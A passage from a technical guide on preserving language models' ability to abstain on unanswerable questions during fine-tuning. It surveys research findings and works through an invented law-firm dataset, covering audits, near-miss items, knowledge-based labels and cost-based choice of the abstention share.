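Models trained with their method learned the news about as well as those trained with ordinary SFT, but the method protected truthfulness hardly any better. Shenfeld and colleagues' method kept TruthfulQA scores between 53% and 54%, but the models could answer at most about 10% of the news questions, compared with 35% to 48% after SFT. The TruthfulQA scores may have changed little because the models learned little.

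Two related studies train models directly for abstention. *KbSD* (2026) combines self-distillation with rewards for refusing when a search agent lacks the knowledge to answer. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026), which uses a weak and a strong teacher, reports correct abstention rates of 72% and 73% on SQuAD 2.0 for two models. Unanswerable questions made up 27% of the training prompts for one model and 50% for the other, so the result doesn't show how well distillation works without them.

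### What each method needs and when it fails

| | SEAT | Neuron restoration | Self-distillation (Kaplan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to apply it | During fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | During fine-tuning |
| Earlier weights needed | Original model | Original model | Copy from early in training |
| Extra data | Renamed copies of the training questions | 128 honesty examples and 128 task examples | None |
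| Extra computation | Both models process every renamed copy | About 4 minutes | The teacher processes every training batch |
| Evidence on abstention | High recall, mostly on invented names | Higher recall, but much more false abstention | None, only retained facts |

These methods require access to the weights, so a developer who fine-tunes through a company's API usually can't use them. Only neuron restoration can help after fine-tuning, and a developer who kept only the fine-tuned weights would need to find the exact original version of the model.

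All three methods also depend on an original model that abstained well. If the original model would have guessed whom Darven Kolstead met in Moscow, SEAT's penalty trains the new model to keep guessing. A model like Falcon3-3B, which made too many tool calls even before fine-tuning, has little restraint to protect or restore. It is therefore worth testing the original model on answerable and unanswerable questions before choosing a method.

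Even a good original model may lose kinds of abstention that these methods don't cover. SEAT's renamed copies show the model unfamiliar names, but a question that asks for a dog's dose without giving the dog's weight contains none. If models learn to decline only on particular cues, as Kovalenko and Redchych concluded, the copies may not help much with that question, and any protection would have to come from the frozen parameters. The 128 honesty examples used in neuron restoration have the same limitation if they contain only obscure facts.

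## How to include unanswerable items in a specialist dataset

A developer who wants a specialist model to keep abstaining has to decide which unanswerable items to add, how to write them and how many to use. Researchers have mostly tested these decisions one at a time, so the evidence is better for each decision than for all three combined.

The steps use one invented example. A law firm plans to fine-tune an instruct model on 10,000 questions with answers. For 8,000 of them, the prompt includes a contract. The other 2,000 are about general points of law, and the model must answer them from memory.

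### Measure the original model

OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide tells developers to write tests and record a baseline before anything else. A baseline for abstention shows how much of that behavior fine-tuning could remove, an amount that varied widely among the small models Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned.

It helps to ask every test question twice, as *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) does. The model may refuse the first time but must answer the second time. The second answers show how many of the refused questions the model would have got right, which the usual false abstention rate doesn't measure.

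The baseline should also use the best available prompt, because prompting alone may produce much of the desired abstention. In *Abstain-R1*, adding five solved examples to the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's abstention recall from 9% to 59%. False abstention rose from 19% to 23%.

The law firm collects 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable test questions. The original model answers 45% of the unanswerable ones and declines 42 of the answerable ones (6%). When it has to answer those 42, it gets 18 right, so it loses 18 correct answers by declining. The firm then fine-tunes a copy on the unchanged dataset, and the copy answers 80% of the unanswerable questions. If the copy had declined as many of these as the original did, the firm could have stopped here.

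### Audit the existing targets

A dataset can contain abstentions where it should have answers. Kovalenko and Redchych's model ignored its tools because its training data included stock refusals from public datasets. A text search for phrases such as "I don't have access" would have found many of these refusals.

A specialist dataset can also contain answers that the prompt doesn't support. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* warns that a model may learn to make things up if its training examples lack the information needed for the response. *Sufficient Context* (2024) shows how much damage such items can do, even in a dataset with plenty of abstentions. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B-Instruct on 2,000 questions with retrieved documents. They tested three versions of the data, which either kept all the answers, changed a random 20% of them to "I don't know", or changed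 the same number only where the documents were insufficient.

| Training | Musique: correct | Musique: abstained | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 46.6% | 9.2% |
| Answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 43.4% | 0% |
| 20% "I don't know", at random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 41.6% | 0.8% |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient documents | 23.0% | 2.2% | 41.2% | 2.0% |

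Training only on answers removed all of the instruct model's abstention. Relabelling a fifth of the data restored almost none of it, although smaller shares had large effects in other studies.

The training answers left unchanged probably explain part of this. Only about 44% of the HotpotQA questions the researchers used had sufficient documents, so roughly 1,120 of the 2,000 training questions did not. Relabelling 400 of those left about 720 that still trained the model to answer without support. The researchers also kept whichever version of each model gave the most correct answers, which favours versions that rarely abstain. They report that results varied greatly between versions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that 20% is too little, but a good reason to fix every unsupported answer.

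The firm's lawyers, helped by a language model that flags suspicious items, sort the 8,000 contract questions as follows.

| Finding | Items | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The contract supports the answer | 7,600 | Keep |
| The answer isn't in the supplied text | 350 | Change the target to an abstention |
| The target correctly says that the contract is silent | 30 | Keep |
| The target refuses a question that the contract answers | 20 | Delete |

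Many of the 350 unsupported answers relied on schedules left out of the prompt. The firm could restore the missing pages, but users will also forget to attach schedules, so these items are useful as they are.

### List how real questions will be unanswerable

A model tends to learn the particular cues in its abstention examples, so the examples should cover the kinds of unanswerable questions that users ask. The best source is a log of real questions. If there is no log, a developer can ask future users what they would want to know, as EHRSQL did with hospital staff.

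Reading logs takes time, and a model can help find candidate unanswerable questions through pseudo-labelling. The winners of the hospital database competition used this method. Their paper, *LG AI Research & KAIST at EHRSQL 2024* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2024), points out that questions are easy to collect from a live service, but checking whether the database can answer them is slow. A developer who copies this method should have a person confirm the labels.

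The firm's lawyers read 500 logged questions and judge 75 of them (15%) unanswerable.

| Kind | Example | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract lacks the fact | What is the cap on liability? | 27 | Training |
| The fact is in a missing document | What are the support hours in Schedule 3? | 16 | Training |
| The user left out a detail | How much notice must I give? (The periods differ for buyer and supplier.) | 12 | Training |
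| The answer depends on future events | Will the supplier renew? | 7 | Training |
| The question has a false premise | When does the exclusivity period end? (There isn't one.) | 8 | Testing only |
| Clauses contradict each other | Is the payment term 30 or 60 days? | 5 | Testing only |

### Build near-identical pairs

Pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions that differ in a single fact make it much harder for a model to tell the two apart by style or topic. Sato and colleagues' results support using such pairs, though the results come from one small model.

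Shi, Zhao and Song used five kinds of edit to make competition problems unanswerable, and each has an equivalent for contracts.

| Edit | Mathematics example | Contract equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Delete key information | Consecutive integers no longer start at 1 | Remove the sentence that gives the notice period |
| Make key information ambiguous | "The set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" becomes a set of "some positive integers" | Change "30 days" to "a reasonable period" and ask for the number of days |
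| Add an unrealistic condition | A clock shows 25:15 | Give two different payment terms, with no rule about which applies |
| Ask about an unrelated object | Asks for a clock's "previous angle", though the problem gives only one time | Ask about the guarantor's duties when there is no guarantor |
| Delete the question | The problem describes five integers and then stops | Describe a late delivery without asking anything |

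The researchers advise against edits such as 25:15, which a model could spot without doing any mathematics. They let the language model that wrote the items choose an edit for each problem, or make no edit if none would work.

The choice of generator made a large difference. The two researchers who checked the items accepted 87% of o3-mini's but only 67% of GPT-4o's. Many of GPT-4o's problems were still answerable, and others were obviously broken. The researchers agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so even experts find it hard to tell whether such a problem has a solution. Ross and colleagues, who split the job into small steps and gave the generator a list of mistakes to avoid, estimated that 92% of their generated tool-calling questions were sound.

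The firm wants 2,400 valid items. It needs about 2,760 candidates if 87% are valid, and about 3,590 if 67% are. If a lawyer spends three minutes checking each one, using the weaker generator adds about 42 hours of work.

Deleting text from a contract can cause two further problems. The deleted notice period may also appear in a schedule, so the question still has an answer. A simple check is to ask a strong model the question using the edited contract, and discard the item if the model can still quote the right answer. The deletion may also leave a visible gap, such as a jump from clause 11 to clause 13, and the model being trained could learn to look for gaps. Removing an irrelevant clause from the answerable copy prevents this, because both copies then have a gap. Both precautions are based on common sense and have not been tested.

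### Include near misses

In tool calling, training on near misses, where the available tools almost fit the request, preserved models' restraint about calling tools when none fit. Ordinary fine-tuning removed that restraint. Models easily handled random mismatches between requests and tools. Including near misses is among the better-supported steps, although the evidence comes from small models.

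Ross and colleagues created unanswerable items in two ways. They either removed one required detail from a request, which the model should then ask for, or had a language model write a related request that the tool couldn't handle. They removed a detail only if the tool needed at least two, because removing the only one would leave an empty question such as "What is the current stock price?" with no company named.

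The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a small Microsoft model, includes the prompt its developers used to make factual questions unanswerable. They had GPT-4o change a name, date or place so that each question stayed plausible but nobody could answer it. For example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" might become a question about Edgar Greenwood. They also told GPT-4o not to write silly or obviously fictional questions and to rate each result for quality.

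The firm's near-miss questions are about something close to what the contract contains. For example, one contract caps the supplier's liability for data loss, and the question asks for the cap on late delivery, which the contract doesn't give. A model that confuses the two caps would report the data-loss figure.

Synthetic questions should also sound like real ones. When Katerenchuk and colleagues generated banking questions in a single step, the questions averaged 19.6 words, while real customers' questions averaged 9.9. Rewriting them in the style of real queries, such as "min credit score for mortgage", brought the average down to 8.9. If only the unanswerable items are synthetic, the model could learn to recognize them by length alone, so the firm rewrites both halves of each pair with the same tool.

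### Label memory questions by what the model knows

For questions the model must answer from memory, the abstention labels have to fit that particular model. Kang and colleagues' experiment with random labels is strong evidence for this.

Two developers have described how they do this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, adopts the principle that fine-tuning should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Meta's procedure has six steps:

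1. Take a passage from the model's original training data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3 without the passage.
4. Have Llama 3 grade each answer against the passage.
5. Have it grade how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have it write a refusal as the target.

Microsoft started from trivia questions and ran Phi-4 several times on each. The training target was the correct answer if the model was usually right and a refusal if it was usually wrong. Every altered question also had a refusal as its target. Microsoft then added preference training that ranked correct answers above refusals and refusals above wrong answers. The preference pairs used only the first five tokens of each response, probably because the opening words largely determine whether the model answers or declines.

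Both procedures are consistent with the experiments on the main point, but Meta's rule is more cautious. If a model answers a question correctly three times in ten, the question would get a refusal target under Microsoft's rule but probably not under Meta's. Results from An and colleagues suggest leaving such borderline questions out as a compromise.

Neither account shows that the problem is solved. Microsoft reports that Phi-4 almost never said it didn't know without this training, but that the finished model still sometimes invents a biography when asked about a plausible name. Meta's description doesn't include separate results for its method. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the same model family, was one of the models that became less likely to abstain after further fine-tuning, so a developer can't assume that the effect of the provider's training will last.

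The firm has the model answer each of its 2,000 questions about general law ten times. It keeps the answers to the 1,200 questions the model usually gets right, uses an abstention as the answer to the 420 it never gets right, and leaves out the 380 in between. For long answers that mix known and unknown claims, the firm could use Becker and colleagues' claim-by-claim method, but they describe it as better suited to diagnosis than to preparing large datasets.

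### Write targets that explain what is missing

The target response to an unanswerable question should identify the missing information, because "I don't know" alone gives the user no next step. For example, a lawyer who reads "The contract caps liability for data loss but not for late delivery" knows where the gap is and can check it. If the user can supply the missing fact, the target response should include a request for it.

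Learning to abstain doesn't by itself teach a model to explain its abstentions. In *Abstain-R1*'s tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right explanation in only 5% of its abstentions on unanswerable questions. The 32-billion-parameter version did so in 54%, and a much smaller model trained on explanations did so in 81%.

There is less evidence that explanations help a model decide when to abstain. Without the reward for a correct explanation, abstention recall fell from 68% to 65%, but false abstention also fell, from 20% to 17%. The main reason to write informative targets is that they are more useful.

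The prompts in training examples need as much care as the target responses. OpenAI advises developers to take the instructions that worked best before fine-tuning and include them in every training example. That is sensible if the finished product will always send those instructions. Otherwise, some examples should omit the instruction to abstain when unsure, because a model trained with it in every example may not abstain when it is missing.

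### Choose the share by cost

In its brief guidance on the balance of refusals, OpenAI warns that if 60% of training responses are "I cannot answer this" but only 5% of responses should be in use, the model will probably refuse too often. This seems right for extreme cases, but the experiments show that the share of refusals in the data doesn't determine the refusal rate in use. In *Sufficient Context*, training data with 20% abstention targets produced abstention rates of 1% or 2%. In Katerenchuk and colleagues' experiments, the refusal rate depended heavily on the order of training. Ross and colleagues got their best results with twice as many tool calls as items that called for declining or asking a question.

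(OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and is moving its fine-tuning guides to legacy documentation, so this advice may not be updated.)

A developer therefore has to try several shares of unanswerable items. About 10% is a reasonable place to start, because it was enough for several models and lowered their accuracy by only a few points. Accuracy alone is a poor way to choose between versions, and so are some combined scores. The Phi-4 report describes a model that answers 6% of very hard questions correctly and 94% incorrectly. Training might change this to 3% correct, 3% incorrect and 94% declined. Most users would prefer the trained version, but its F1 score on that test would fall from 6% to 5.6%.

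The firm sets a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer, because someone may act on it, and 1 point for declining an answerable question, because a lawyer then has to look up the answer. A correct abstention has no penalty. By the break-even formula, the model should answer an answerable question only if its answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

After the audit and the relabelling, the firm has 8,800 items with answers and 800 with abstentions. It trains one version of the model on these items and three more on the same items plus 400, 1,400 or 2,400 of the new unanswerable ones. All four versions make the same number of passes through their data. The firm expects 150 of every 1,000 real questions to be unanswerable.

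| Version | Abstention items | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions wrong | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 45% | 6% | 14% | 1,916 |
| Unchanged dataset | 30 correct ones (0.3%) | 80% | 2% | 9% | 1,982 |
| Audited and relabelled | 800 (8%) | 50% | 4% | 7% | 1,379 |
| 400 items added | 1,200 (12%) | 28% | 6% | 7% | 1,066 |
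| 1,400 items added | 2,200 (20%) | 16% | 10% | 6% | 835 |
| 2,400 items added | 3,200 (27%) | 12% | 22% | 6% | 877 |

The 20% version has a total penalty of 835. Answers to unanswerable questions contribute 150 × 0.16 × 10 = 240, needless abstentions contribute 850 × 0.10 × 1 = 85, and other wrong answers contribute 850 × 0.06 × 10 = 510.

Fine-tuning on the unchanged dataset made the model better at answering contract questions but slightly more costly to use. The 20% version costs the least as long as a wrong answer costs about 1.3 to 17 times as much as a needless abstention, so the firm doesn't need precise costs. The share of unanswerable questions the model receives matters more. If it were 30% instead of 15%, the 27% version would cost slightly less than the 20% version, at 934 compared with 970.

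Small differences in a table like this may be noise. With 300 unanswerable test questions, a rate of 16% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the last two versions may be equally good at declining them. The gap between declining 10% and 22% of answerable questions is much too large to be due to chance.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the reward matters as well as the share of unanswerable items. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide says tasks should be "guess-proof", because lucky guesses make the training signal noisy. Like Goldberg, it warns that the method can't help a model that never succeeds at the task. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. But *KARL* (2026) reports the same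 kind of collapse into constant abstention that Arora and colleagues found, so developers should watch both error rates during training.

### Test on kinds of question left out of training

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide recommends test data with roughly the same diversity of inputs and responses as the training data. Such a test shows whether the model has learned from its examples, but not whether it will abstain on new kinds of questions. *KARL* found that methods based on a fixed set of prepared labels, including *R-Tuning*, generalised poorly across subjects and question formats. These methods either lost a lot of accuracy or failed to reduce made-up answers.

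The test should let the model write its own response instead of choosing from fixed options. After preference training, Ross and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 51.0 when the test compared the probabilities of four prewritten responses, but 64.3 when another language model judged the responses it wrote itself. The training had taught it to decline in a way that the prewritten responses didn't match.

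The firm left questions with false premises or about contradictory clauses out of both its training data and the test used for the cost table. When it now tests the 20% version on these questions, the model answers 48% of them, three times its rate on the kinds of unanswerable questions it was trained on. They make up 13 of the 75 unanswerable questions in the log, so including them raises the overall rate from 16% to about 22% and the expected cost from 835 to 918.

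That is still less than half the cost of the original model, so the firm keeps the 20% share. It replaces some of the simplest deletions in the training data with false premises and contradictions, then retrains. Because the model has now trained on those types of question, they no longer test how it handles something new. The lawyers therefore write a new test set about amendments that may have replaced the relevant clause. They also write an answerable partner for each question, in case the model has learned to decline anything that mentions an amendment.
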